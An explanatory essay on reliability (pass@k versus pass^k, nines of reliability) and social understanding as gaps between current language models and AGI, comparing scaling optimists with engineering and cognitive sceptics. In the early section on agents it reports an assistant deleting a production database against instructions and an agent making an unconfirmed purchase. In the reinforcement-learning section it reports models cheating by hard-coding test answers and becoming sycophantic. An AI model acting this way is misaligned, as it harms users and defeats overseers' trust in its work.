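# Reliability and social understanding as gaps between current AI and general intelligence

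## What the two gaps are and why they are counted as part of general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that could do the range of cognitive work a capable human adult can. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud; Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Definitions still differ. *Do we already have AGI?* (Todd, 2026) lists four prominent ones, including OpenAI's, which requires a system to beat humans at most economically valuable work.

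The leading AI systems today are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and are then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Much of their progress has come from scaling, which means using more computation, data and training without a new kind of design. Models now pass very hard exams, but a model can still fail at a task it completed an hour earlier, which is a gap in reliability, or do what someone said but miss what the person meant, which is a gap in social understanding.

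Unreliability was the concern people raised most often in a global study of over 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic, cited in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). This concern covered wrong or invented answers and the work of checking them.

### Models, harnesses and agents

A language model by itself only produces text. To make it do other work, developers wrap it in a harness, the ordinary software that gives the model its tools, memory, permissions and limits. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, describe the harness as the code that determines when the model is used and whether it can reach a browser, a command line or a financial service. An agent is a model that uses such tools over many steps to complete a task.

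Mistakes can do more harm when AI systems act as agents. Schneier and Raghavan observe that when a voice assistant misunderstood a request, the result was annoying but not dangerous. Rabanser and colleagues describe how an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and how OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Both agents exceeded their authorised scope, which covers what an agent has express or reasonably implied permission to do.

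### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, and developers usually report it as average accuracy over a set of tasks. Reliability is how dependably a system performs its intended function over a stated period and under stated conditions. Two systems with the same high average can fail in very different ways, and the difference matters to anyone who uses them.

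Take two systems and a hundred tasks. The steady system always solves the same fifty and always fails the other fifty. The erratic system has an even chance on every task, every time. Both average 50%. Now run every task eight times and compute two measures: pass@8, the chance that at least one of the eight attempts succeeds, and pass^8, the chance that all eight succeed. (In general the measures are pass@k and pass^k, for k attempts.)

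| | Average accuracy | pass@8 | pass^8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady system | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic system | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Repeating a task doesn't change the steady system's results. The erratic system has a (1/2)^8, or 1 in 256, chance of succeeding eight times in a row and the same chance of failing eight times in a row, so at least one of its eight attempts nearly always succeeds.

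Researchers began with pass@k, which they used for code generation, where a programmer can run automatic tests on every attempt and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where the agent has to get it right each time. To estimate pass^k, an evaluator runs a task n times and counts c successes. The unbiased estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain no failure, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. (For pass@k the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).) The evaluator then averages over tasks. A single failure can lower the estimate sharply, since nine successes in ten runs give an estimated pass^8 of 9/45, or 20%.

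Real systems fall between steady and erratic. Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on customer requests to a simulated shop. It completed about 61% of tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was only about 25%. A 61% chance on every task would have given a pass^8 of about 2%, and a perfectly steady model would have stayed at 61%. So GPT-4o must have completed some tasks nearly every time, while its results on others changed from run to run. Part of the variation came from the customer, played by a second language model that worded things differently on each run. These figures are from 2024 and serve as an illustration, not a report on current models.

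Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, with twelve metrics across the four. Consistency means getting the same outcome when the same task is run again.

Whether the steady system is better than the erratic one depends on the work. If there is an easy and accurate way to check answers, the erratic system is far more useful, because eight attempts would solve almost everything. Repeated attempts don't help when a mistake can't be undone, such as deleting a database. The attempts must also be independent. If one misleading document or one blind spot in the model spoils all eight, they are little more useful than one. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single fault makes several supposedly independent components fail together.

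The steady system has a different advantage, because its users can confine it to the fifty tasks it can do once they know which ones those are. The operational envelope of a reliability claim is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions the claim covers, and Rabanser and colleagues point out that a less capable system can be highly reliable within such an envelope.

It would help if a system's confidence showed which tasks it can do reliably. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate, and discrimination is how well confidence scores separate successes from failures. Suppose a steady system always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the rest, while an erratic system has a 50% chance of success on every task. If both report 50% confidence in every answer, they are perfectly calibrated, because half of their answers are right, but they have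 no discrimination. The steady system could in principle do much better by reporting 100% on the tasks it can do and 0% on the rest. The erratic system could not do this before an attempt, because nothing about the task determines whether the attempt will succeed.

A similar caution applies to the time horizon, a common summary of what agents can do. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours could always succeed on half of the two-hour tasks and always fail on the rest, or it could have a 50% chance of success on each one.

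### Water in the refrigerator

The definition of reliability mentions an *intended* function, so somebody has to work out what was intended. In a 1980s book, Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores illustrated the difficulty with an exchange that Schneier and Raghavan quote. One person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and the other says yes. The first person looks, sees none, and asks where it is. The other replies, "In the cells of the eggplant."

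The reply is true but useless to somebody who wants a drink, as a person asking this in a kitchen usually does. Someone about to store a thing that moisture would ruin might ask the same question and be glad to hear about the eggplant. Schneier and Raghavan argue that a more careful question would not solve the problem, because nobody can list every caveat and exception to a request. People get by because a competent listener makes a reasonable guess or asks for clarification. Linguists call this pragmatics, in which meaning depends on the situation, earlier conversation and shared culture as well as on the words.

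Social context is the roles, relationships, norms, history and unstated expectations that determine what an act or remark means. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want, know and feel. The eggplant reply shows a lack of theory of mind if the speaker failed to infer that the other person was thirsty. But someone who infers this correctly can still misread the social context, for example by offering a guest a bottle that a housemate has labelled as her own.

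A system that gave the eggplant reply eight times out of eight would be perfectly consistent but would lack social understanding. The opposite also occurs, when a system is capable of social understanding but finds the sensible reading of a request on only, say, six attempts out of eight. People misunderstand requests too. Schneier and Raghavan give the example of a friend who brings a hot coffee when you wanted an iced one, and they expect more such misunderstandings the more two people differ in age, culture and background. AI should therefore be compared with how well people usually understand each other, not with perfect understanding.

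### How two frameworks treat these abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the range and level of cognitive skill of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of ability tests. Each of ten domains counts for 10% of the score.

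| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

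Unreliable recall enters under long-term memory retrieval. Six of the ten points there are for fluency, and four are for accuracy, including not making things up (the field's word is hallucination). One sample question asks how Napoleon won his South African campaign, which never took place. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero out of four. That zero is coarser than it looks. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions, and that Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often. (Khoja is a co-author of the framework.)

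Social inference gets even less weight. Theory of mind is worth two points within on-the-spot reasoning; GPT-4 earned neither and GPT-5 earned both. In the sample question, Mary carries a can of crisps with mould inside to the supermarket cashier, and the system must judge whether she is likely to know about the mould. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the other domains cover further interpersonal skills, such as cognitive empathy under common sense and recognition of facial emotion under image captioning. Even so, a system with no theory of mind could in principle score 98%.

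This scoring does not measure consistency from run to run separately. The closest item is under long-term memory storage, and it requires a system to remember a person's rules, preferences and corrections and apply them consistently without a reminder. That item involves both reliability and social understanding, and both models scored zero on the part of the test that includes it.

There seem to be no newer official scores. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% is for a model more than a year old. Todd expects that GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, would do better in an agent's harness, especially on memory, but he doubts that it would reach 100% in every domain. He gives no measurements for either claim.

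Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, divide general intelligence differently, into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. Social cognition covers reading social cues, theory of mind, and the skills to act according to social norms, including cooperation and negotiation.

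Burnell and colleagues propose scoring each faculty separately, with no total. An evaluator would give the same tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then report the share of those adults the system outperforms in each faculty. They write that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence, so social cognition counts for much more than two points in a hundred. Such a system, they argue, would probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. One with weak social understanding, for instance, should struggle in complicated dealings with people. They also concede that the evidence linking each faculty to practical performance has yet to be gathered.

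Burnell and colleagues count two parts of reliability under metacognition: knowing how likely one is to be right and noticing one's own errors. But they treat variation between runs as measurement noise, though they note that repeated runs can give wildly different results, especially on complex tasks with many steps. Averaging out this variation makes sense if the aim is to estimate average performance, but it gives the steady system and the erratic system from the worked example the same score. For deployment decisions, they call for separate end-to-end tests on the actual work.

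*Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), DeepMind's announcement of the framework, names the five abilities where the evaluation gap is largest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. It also opens a public contest for new tests of all five. Social cognition and metacognition, the part of reliability that concerns self-knowledge, are therefore among the abilities that researchers measure worst.

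### Three claims to keep apart

People who argue about these gaps often fail to separate three claims: that a gap exists, that scaling will not close it, and that a system with the gap is not generally intelligent. For example, the forum post *unsolved research problems on the road to agi* lists reliability among six unsolved problems, dismisses scaling as "forlorn", and concludes that AGI is as far away as the solutions are.

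Khoja and Hiscott agree that the gaps exist and that GPT-5 was not AGI, but they expect ordinary research and engineering to deal with hallucination and most of the other shortfalls. They think only continual learning needs a breakthrough. Khoja put the chance of a publicly released model scoring above 95% on the framework at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030, and later wrote that newer models had made him more confident. Ordinary engineering includes more than scaling, so even these optimists do not claim that bigger models alone will be enough.

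Tests can measure whether a gap exists, though their results go out of date quickly, but whether scaling will close it is a forecast. A gap that scaling leaves open might still close through work on the scaffolding around the model, and sources differ on whether that would count. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of "capability contortions", such as attaching a search engine to a model to make up for poor recall, because the workaround can hide a weakness that remains. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including built-in tools, though they admit that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. Some people think that only the right scaffolding is missing, but Todd replies that some of the gaps look like gaps in raw skill, and that if nobody has built the scaffolding yet, we do not have AGI yet either.

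Whether a system with the gap is generally intelligent depends mostly on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the weights and the rule for adding up scores remain discretionary in Hendrycks and colleagues' psychometric approach. A system that scored zero for avoiding hallucination and full marks on everything else would reach 96%, which is above Khoja's threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total can hide a crippling weakness, and recommend publishing the whole profile. OpenAI's economic definition would probably be harder for an erratic system to meet. Todd reads it as requiring that, for almost any job, you would rather hire the AI than a person, and few employers would hire someone who did each task correctly only half the time.

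## The view that better models will close both gaps

Many of the people who expect better models to close both gaps work at the companies that build them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has set out the general theory most fully. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still believes the hypothesis he held in 2017, which he called the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, clever new methods matter little, and progress depends on computation, the quantity, quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and a couple of measures that keep training numerically stable.

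Developers first scaled up pretraining, the initial stage of learning from text. They now add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Amodei said that Anthropic sees the same pattern in both. On many tasks the score rises with the logarithm of training, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. (Each new step then also costs ten times as much as the last.)

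Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that, behind public claims that AI has hit a wall or made a breakthrough, there has been "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities". He has a commercial interest in AI, but he also sees results that outsiders don't. However, a trend in general ability doesn't by itself show that models will consistently do the same task properly or understand what their users mean.

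### Abilities once called missing

Past test results are probably the most persuasive part of the case. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles that most people find easy. In one puzzle from the first version, the solver has to make each shape a square by adding one pixel. According to *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026), a forum post from July, no model reached the 85% target on that version until December 2024. The third version consists of small puzzle games. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes it as a test of whether an agent can adapt to unfamiliar interactive environments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored under 10% on it in July 2026. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 62.7% for a newer OpenAI model.

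Models have made similar progress in mathematics. When the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, in November 2024, leading models solved under 2% of them. A month later OpenAI reported about 25% for its model o3, although Epoch AI measured only about 10% when it tested the released version. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol has since solved open research problems, such as the cycle double cover conjecture in graph theory.

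The ARC-AGI-3 scores need more careful interpretation because they depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model. OpenAI blamed part of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result on the official setup. When its researchers let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense old material, the score tripled, and the model finished all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had passed the first. Elias Mercer reported in EconoTimes (2026) that Astra's score also varied, from 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness to 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own system. These results support the optimists' view, since a model may have abilities that its harness keeps it from showing. They also mean that better models don't account for all of the rise in scores.

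A commenter under *Current Limitations of LLMs* objected to this way of arguing, saying that once a test becomes famous, laboratories train for it, and the model gains only one more narrow skill out of the vast number that people have. As evidence, the commenter noted that models had struggled with each new version of ARC-AGI. The post's writer replied that models learn whole categories of problem, perhaps a few dozen in all, and that they picked up poetry and desktop computer use without much explicit training. Astra's jump two months later doesn't settle the disagreement, since both would have expected it. A better test would be a task that nobody has had a reason to train for.

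### What "AGI's Last Bottlenecks" counts as left to do

Khoja and Hiscott sorted the abilities on which GPT-5 lost points by how big an advance they thought each one needed. They put nearly all of them in the smallest category, incremental "business-as-usual" work. The two larger categories were a standard breakthrough, such as the first reasoning models of 2024, and a paradigm shift, such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

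Khoja and Hiscott's evidence is mostly the speed of recent gains. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. They think the remaining problems with on-the-spot reasoning are mostly problems with seeing, because leading models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when someone describes the puzzles to them in words. Their case is weakest on intuitive physics. The best models barely beat chance at judging whether the events in a video are physically possible, and Khoja and Hiscott have no trend of improvement to cite. They only expect that general progress will improve this ability along with the others.

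Their argument about hallucination rests on SimpleQA, a test taken without internet access, so a good score requires a model to recall facts and recognise when to decline to answer. Anthropic's models did much better than OpenAI's and came close to human rates of making things up. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the problem is "tractable with business-as-usual engineering". The inference seems sound up to a point. If two companies build the same general kind of model and one company's model hallucinates far less, the general design doesn't determine the rate. But a model can also hallucinate less by declining more questions, so judging the result also requires knowing how many questions it still answered correctly.

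Khoja and Hiscott don't discuss repeated runs of the same task, and they don't list social understanding among the bottlenecks. GPT-5 had already earned full marks for theory of mind in the scoring they use.

### Hard tasks become easy ones

On this view, much of current AI's unreliability comes from incomplete capability. A student who half understands long division gets some problems right and others wrong, and may solve a problem one day and get it wrong the next. Once the student fully understands the method, most of the errors go away.

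A simple formula from exam design shows how this might work for models. Let *a* be the model's ability and *d* the difficulty of the task, and let the chance of success be 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)). When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. A gain in ability of 2.2 units brings the chance to 90%, a further 2.4 brings it to 99%, and a further 2.3 to 99.9%. Engineers call these steps "nines", and on this formula each extra nine takes about the same gain in ability. The effect on repeated runs is dramatic:

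| Chance of success on one run | pass^8 |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

*Current Limitations of LLMs* calls reliability the biggest obstacle and also the one where progress is clearest. Its figures come from METR, a research organisation that compares AI agents with skilled people. On tasks that take a person four minutes, GPT-4 succeeded 29% of the time, and Claude Mythos, about three years later, succeeded 99% of the time. The post concludes that models will eventually succeed 99% of the time on tasks where they now succeed about half the time.

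The formula leaves out errors unrelated to difficulty. If a model fails on 3% of runs however easy the task is, more ability would never raise its success rate above 97%, or its pass^8 above about 78%. The argument works only if this error rate is tiny or also falls as models improve. Even if the formula is right, users may still find their models unreliable, because people give a model harder work as soon as it can do the old work.

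### Rewarding reliability

Developers can also train for reliability directly. In Patel's *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025), Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, said researchers finally had proof that it can bring a model to "expert human reliability and performance" if it has a good feedback loop. The loop needs a trustworthy signal of success, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem or a program that passes its tests. Douglas thought the proof was conclusive only for competitive programming and mathematics. He admitted that models sometimes cheat, for example by writing a test's expected answers directly into the program.

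Patel brought up a study from Tsinghua University that seems to undercut this. Given enough attempts, a model without the extra training could answer questions as well as one with it. The training had apparently taught the model nothing new and had only made right answers more likely. Douglas replied that the study used Llama and Qwen models and probably a modest amount of reinforcement learning. But for reliability, the finding is close to good news. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts already has the capability and needs a higher chance of getting the answer right, which is what the training provided. Trenton Bricken, Douglas's colleague, made the same connection, saying that narrowing a model down to sensible actions "comes back to the nines of reliability".

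Models may hallucinate because developers have been rewarding the wrong thing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and tests favour guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% confident. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, want the field to change the scoring of the benchmarks that already dominate the leaderboards, because they think adding separate hallucination tests won't be enough.

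One challenge to this view is a 2024 mathematical proof by Xu and colleagues, cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. The proof rules out perfection, but people have false memories too, and the optimists only need models to have an error rate as low as a competent person's.

### Social life in the training text

Amodei and the other optimists say much less about social understanding, so this part of their case has to be pieced together. Human text is full of people dealing with each other, in novels, letters and arguments on internet forums. Keeping track of what each person knows and wants helps to predict the next line of a quarrel. A model that gets better at predicting such text should therefore pick up social knowledge.

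Some of what Amodei says fits this view. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he writes that models inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations and "personas" from pretraining. He also told Patel that an early GPT model generalised poorly because it had learned from a narrow body of fiction, and that models generalised once developers trained them on a broad sample of the internet. Three years earlier, he had correctly predicted to Patel that systems would be hard to tell from a well-educated person over an hour's conversation. Patel agreed that this had come true but was unsatisfied, because he had assumed that such a system could also do a large part of office work.

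Patel's example was his own video editors, who spend months learning his tastes and what his audience likes. Their work depends on social context, including a history and many expectations that nobody has written into the job description. Amodei answered that a model with good control of a computer could learn this by looking through earlier interviews and the history of edits, reading what viewers say online, and questioning Patel and his staff. Patel doubted it, suggesting that programmers' agents do well because the code serves as a written memory of the project, and few other jobs have anything like that. Who is right depends a good deal on how much of what people expect of each other is recorded where a model can read it, and neither man had a measurement of that.

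Rewards are also harder to design here. Tests can show whether a program works, but no such test shows whether a remark was tactful. Douglas warned that a user's thumbs-up can be a terrible training signal, citing OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement. More training on approval could produce a model that pleases people without understanding them any better. Amodei's answer is that skills learned on checkable tasks already carry over substantially to tasks that nobody can check automatically.

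### What the optimists concede

Amodei calls the frontier of ability "a little bit uneven" and denies that we have basically reached AGI. Scores on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, rose from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a year and a quarter, but he still thinks computer use "has to pass a point of reliability" before models can do jobs like the video editor's. He gave a 90% chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His one basic technical doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify. His examples were planning a mission to Mars and writing a novel, but much of social life also seems hard to verify.

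Douglas and Bricken disagreed about whether a lack of reliability was holding agents back. Douglas had said in 2024 that missing nines were the problem, but a year later he took this back and blamed a lack of context and the difficulty of large, loosely defined tasks. Bricken still blamed the missing nines. When Patel asked whether a model would reliably do his taxes by the end of 2026, Douglas kept answering that it would if someone at a laboratory cared enough to train it to. Patel took this as an admission that models can't do things without explicit training. Douglas's answer is hard to reconcile with the hope that models will generalise broadly.

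Bricken also conceded that people have many innate biases towards following social norms and that a language model has none. He compared the model to a five-year-old who spends a hundred years locked in a room reading the internet and then gets a few lessons in table manners. That person would know a great deal about social life but would hardly have taken part in it.

### What the view predicts

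One way to test this view is to run each new model eight times on every task in a fixed set. If the view is right, the share of tasks a model passes all eight times (pass^8) should climb towards the share it passes at least once (pass@8), starting with easy tasks whose results software can check. A wide gap in any single model proves little, since even a model with a 90% chance of passing each task would have a pass^8 of only 43%. Strong evidence against the view would be new models that improved on average but kept failing old, easy tasks at the same small rate, especially after developers had trained them specifically to avoid those failures.

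If this view is right about social understanding, stronger general models will misread people less often in live conversation, including in situations no developer trained them for, until they do about as well as people do with each other. Higher scores on written questions wouldn't be enough to confirm this. If those scores rose but live performance didn't, the models would have learned about social life from text without gaining the ability to use that knowledge.

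Two of the forecasts have dates. In May 2025 Douglas said that by the end of 2026 models would know their own weak points well enough to raise them with the user during a task, as a careful person doing someone else's taxes would ask whether a hotel stay was for work. He added that doing this all the time would be "somewhat tricky". In February 2026 Amodei gave roughly even odds that within one to three years Patel would have no reason to prefer a human editor with six months on the job to an AI with the same experience.

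## The views that something other than better models is needed

People who doubt that better models will be enough mostly accept that current models are very capable, but they disagree about what else is needed. Some want developers to build reliability into the whole system, as aircraft makers do. Others think current models lack a basic ability that more training of the same kind won't supply. A third view, which fewer people have developed, is that people are dependable and socially competent partly because others keep correcting them, and a model working alone has nobody to correct it.

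### Reliability as an engineering problem

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, have long argued that tests of AI agents miss much of what matters in practice. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, distinguishes accuracy, which is about how often a system fails, from reliability, which is about what its failures are like. For example, two agents may each fail on one task in a hundred. A company can use the agent if it flags doubtful cases and its mistakes are easy to reverse, but an agent that fails without warning and sometimes charges the wrong customer may be of little use.

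Safety engineers faced the problem of reliability decades ago. A nuclear reactor's protection system must respond the same way every time conditions call for a shutdown, and car makers test what happens when a sensor fails. Aviation aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Few parts are that dependable alone, so the target applies to the whole aircraft, including its spare systems, inspections and crew. On this view, an agent's reliability likewise depends on the model, the harness, and the people and checks around them. Rabanser and colleagues want developers to work on reliability separately from accuracy, and suggest that companies set a threshold an agent must pass before it works unattended.

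They also suggest that the gap between capability and reliability could help explain why AI hasn't had the rapid effects on employment that people predicted for AGI. An assistant that drafts replies for someone to check can be wrong fairly often and still save time, but the company has to keep paying the person who checks. It can save that wage only by letting the assistant send replies unchecked, and then the mistakes reach customers. Patel made a related point in October 2025, when he interviewed Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. He said that if AI does 99% of a job, everything else has to wait for the person who does the last 1%.

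This explanation is plausible but hard to distinguish from other explanations. Rabanser and colleagues add that tests may overstate capability when models have seen the questions in training, and that organisations have their own obstacles to change. Karpathy puts more weight on slow adoption. He looked for the effect of computers and the iPhone in economic growth figures, couldn't find it, and expects growth to stay at its usual 2% a year with AI too.

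Programming gives the reliability explanation some support. It dominates the revenue that AI companies earn from businesses that build on their models, Patel observed, and automatic tests catch many programming mistakes with little effort. But Patel had little success getting models to rewrite transcripts or pick clips from them, although he could easily check the results himself. The output apparently wasn't good enough, which seems more like a lack of capability than of reliability.

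Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, told Patel that progress is "a march of nines", in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". This has become a common way to describe the problem. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. In about 2014, an early Waymo car gave him a perfect drive around Palo Alto, and he thought the technology was very close, but it still took years to become a product. He estimates that the team at Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. He expects the gap between demonstration and product to be largest where failure would do great harm, including in serious software, where one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people.

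Rabanser and colleagues also expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before, which makes a large difference to forecasts. If their reliability scores kept rising in a straight line, agents would reach 100% in about three years. But on a straight line, going from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of 0.9 points, takes a tenth as long as going from 90% to 99%, a gain of nine points. If the two steps take equal effort, the score will seem to stall near the top even while failures keep falling at the same rate.

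In the optimists' exam formula, each additional nine of reliability also requires about the same gain in ability, so the two sides could agree on the shape of the curve. The optimists expect general gains in ability to bring the next nine for many tasks at once, while Karpathy describes developers finding and patching "pockets of behavior" as a product is used in the real world. Patel objected that self-driving took so long partly because engineers first had to solve basic perception and common sense, which language models now have. Putting a model into a new job might then be more like moving a working self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't sure he agreed, since models still have many gaps and software involves a much wider range of tasks than driving. The analogy comes from a single industry, and I don't think either man showed that language models must develop the same way.

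Rabanser and colleagues think that for unattended, high-stakes work, an agent would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before it stopped mattering how the agent fails. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach this. They say it would count heavily against the engineering view if an agent got there through general training, with an ordinary harness and no special work on reliability. They leave open whether general methods will improve every part of reliability together or whether each part will need "painstaking work".

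Their forecast is too recent to have failed, but part of Karpathy's interview is already dated. He said that coding agents still felt like primary school pupils, and Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, highlighted his claim that the "year of agents" would more likely take a decade. Yet Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these tools closely, says coding agents "got really good" in November 2025, only weeks after the interview. Karpathy used "agent" to mean something like an employee or an intern, so his estimate of a decade may still be right.

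### A missing ability

A well-engineered harness can catch many of a model's mistakes, but it can't easily detect when the model has misunderstood what somebody wanted. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the mistakes show that models don't understand things as people do. Her *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) describes systems that do excellent work on one problem and fail on another that looks much the same to a person. Among people, skill at one task usually predicts skill at similar tasks.

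One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190 whatever size the five are. All the models the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on such variations than on the original problems. Those models are old now, but the example illustrates robust abstraction, the ability to extract a rule from particular cases and keep applying it when the details change.

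A lack of this ability could explain some of the unreliability. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and the software usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. If the model has learned the rule well, nearly all the probability should go to words that lead to the right answer. If it relies on a loose resemblance to earlier examples, the probability may be spread over right and wrong answers, and rewording the question may shift it. More training would cover more cases but could leave the same weakness in unfamiliar ones.

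Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". In 2023 he had argued that predicting text well teaches a model about the world and about people's hopes and motivations. The Yale Review quotes both remarks. They're compatible if models build a patchy world model, meaning an internal picture of how things work that supports predictions.

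Researchers have disagreed even about simple evidence for world models. In 2023 one team plotted place data from a language model on a map and found that most cities lay on or near the right continent. Critics replied that people mention nearby places together, so a system that had learned only which words occur together would produce the same clusters. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, sides with the critics and adds that the map put some cities hundreds of miles out to sea. But a rough map pieced together from word patterns is still a map, and the model's reliability depends on whether that map is accurate enough for questions that nobody has asked before.

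Yejin Choi, a computer scientist who works on common sense, connects this to the social gap. In a passage Kannegieter quotes, she says people handle new situations with "rich background knowledge about how the physical and social world works". The person who asked about water in the refrigerator was relying on the listener to have that kind of knowledge. Writers rarely spell it out because they assume readers already have it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a panel's report on the future of AI research. Its chapter on robots and other embodied systems argues that such knowledge can come only from interaction with the world. A system that acts can change something, see what happens and correct its idea of the cause. The chapter also concedes that learning about causes doesn't strictly require a body.

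Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning in 2022 that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", however long it is trained. LeCun has separately argued that errors accumulate over a long output. Mitchell also attributes the difference partly to how people learn. People are curious, intervene in the world and care about the results, whereas a language model learns by predicting the next word in text that somebody else has chosen.

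Others want a different kind of component. The computer scientist Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI panel, told Brodsky, in *Beyond big models*, that models could solve Olympiad problems and still fail at arithmetic that a schoolchild can do. IBM, where she works, has been experimenting with pairing a language model that generates an answer with a separate program that checks it using explicit rules of logic. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) is less specific about the remedy, arguing in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that "pure scaling" had failed and that a trustworthy AI would probably need new ideas. Elon Musk had said that his company's Grok 3 used 15 times the computation of Grok 2, yet when Marcus used it, it gave a confident description of a recent earthquake in Montana that never happened.

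According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, 76% of the 475 researchers the AAAI panel surveyed thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general intelligence. The question was about all current approaches, not only language models, and it didn't cover reliability or social understanding.

The 76% shows that doubts about scaling were common among researchers in early 2025, but it gives little indication of which alternative they favoured. Both an engineer who wanted better checks and an optimist who expected one more breakthrough could have answered "unlikely". The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 67% of respondents were in academia and 53% were in North America. Respondents also chose which themes to answer, and only 31% took the questions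 on embodied AI, for example, so the 76% may be a share of fewer than 475 people. Most respondents hadn't seen the systems released over the following year and a half.

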